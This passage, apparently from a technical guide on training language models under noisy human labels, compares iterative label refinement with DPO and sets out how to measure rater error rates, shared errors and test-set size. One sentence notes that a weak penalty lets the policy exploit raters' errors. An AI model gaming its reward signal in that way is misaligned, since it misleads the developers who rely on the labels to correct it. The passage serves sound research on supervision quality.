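Developers can also use comparisons to replace unreliable demonstrations, rather than for preference training. Demonstrations are example answers that a language model is usually fine-tuned to imitate before RLHF. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, had the fine-tuned model write an alternative to each demonstration and asked a rater to choose between the two. If the rater preferred the alternative, it replaced the demonstration. They then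 fine-tuned the model again on the revised examples and repeated the process.

Small language models supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons. Training larger fine-tuned models on these comparisons with DPO improved them little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. Repairing the examples did better in all four settings, which covered school mathematics, database queries and safe replies to requests. The gains were only a few percentage points. The database result is less certain than the others because the task was BIRD, whose reference answers contain many errors, as an earlier section described.

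Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to conflicting demands on the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. A weak penalty lets the policy exploit the raters' errors, while a strong one keeps the policy from changing enough to unlearn mistakes from the demonstrations. DPO did improve the model when the comparisons were perfectly reliable.

Repair also limits how much harm a wrong comparison can do. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations and 65% of the alternatives are right, independently of each other. If raters choose correctly in 75% of the pairs with exactly one right answer, the share of right examples rises from 60% to 74%. Choosing at random would still raise it to 62.5%, the average of the two sources. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because a model trained on faulty demonstrations will repeat some of their faults, and raters who share the misconception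 behind them will approve them.

In a test with human raters working under time limits, repair again improved the model and outperformed DPO. The researchers didn't compare repair with full reinforcement learning using a separate reward model, so the result may reflect a weakness of DPO as well as the quality of the labels.

### What to measure before choosing

A pilot can supply most of the numbers these calculations need. An expert can relabel a random sample of items to estimate the error rate. With 400 items and a true rate of 25%, the estimate will usually be within 4 points of the truth, which puts the noise factor between 2.9 and 5.8. One label from an expert with a 5% error rate is then worth between 2.4 and 4.7 ordinary ones. This range is narrow enough to reject an expert who charges ten times as much, as long as the errors are random, but too wide to judge one who charges three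 times as much.

To find out whether raters share their errors, the developer can collect three ordinary labels for each of the same 400 items. If the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on about 16% of items. If it is still wrong on nearly 25%, most of the errors are shared. The developer should also sort the errors by features such as length, topic and tone, to find any category where most raters are wrong. Distinguishing an error rate of 60% from one of 50% takes about 100 items from a category.

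The cost of an item is easy to work out but varies widely. Sampling two answers to an existing prompt costs almost nothing, which favours labeling each pair once. A problem written by a specialist, with a reference answer or unit tests, may cost more than many labels. When it does, it makes sense to check each problem several times.

The developer also needs a clean test set, kept out of training and large enough to detect the improvement. Suppose two reward models differ by 2 points in accuracy and rank 10% of test pairs differently. The developer needs about 1,000 clean pairs to put the difference two standard errors above zero, or about 4,000 pairs if 25% of the test labels are wrong at random. If the test labels contain the raters' shared errors, no number of pairs is enough.

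The developer can train one reward model on half of the existing labels and another on all of them, then compare the two on a clean test set. If the second does clearly better, more labels of the same kind are still worth buying. If it only matches the raters' labels more often, it is learning their errors, and the rest of the budget should go to cleaner labels.
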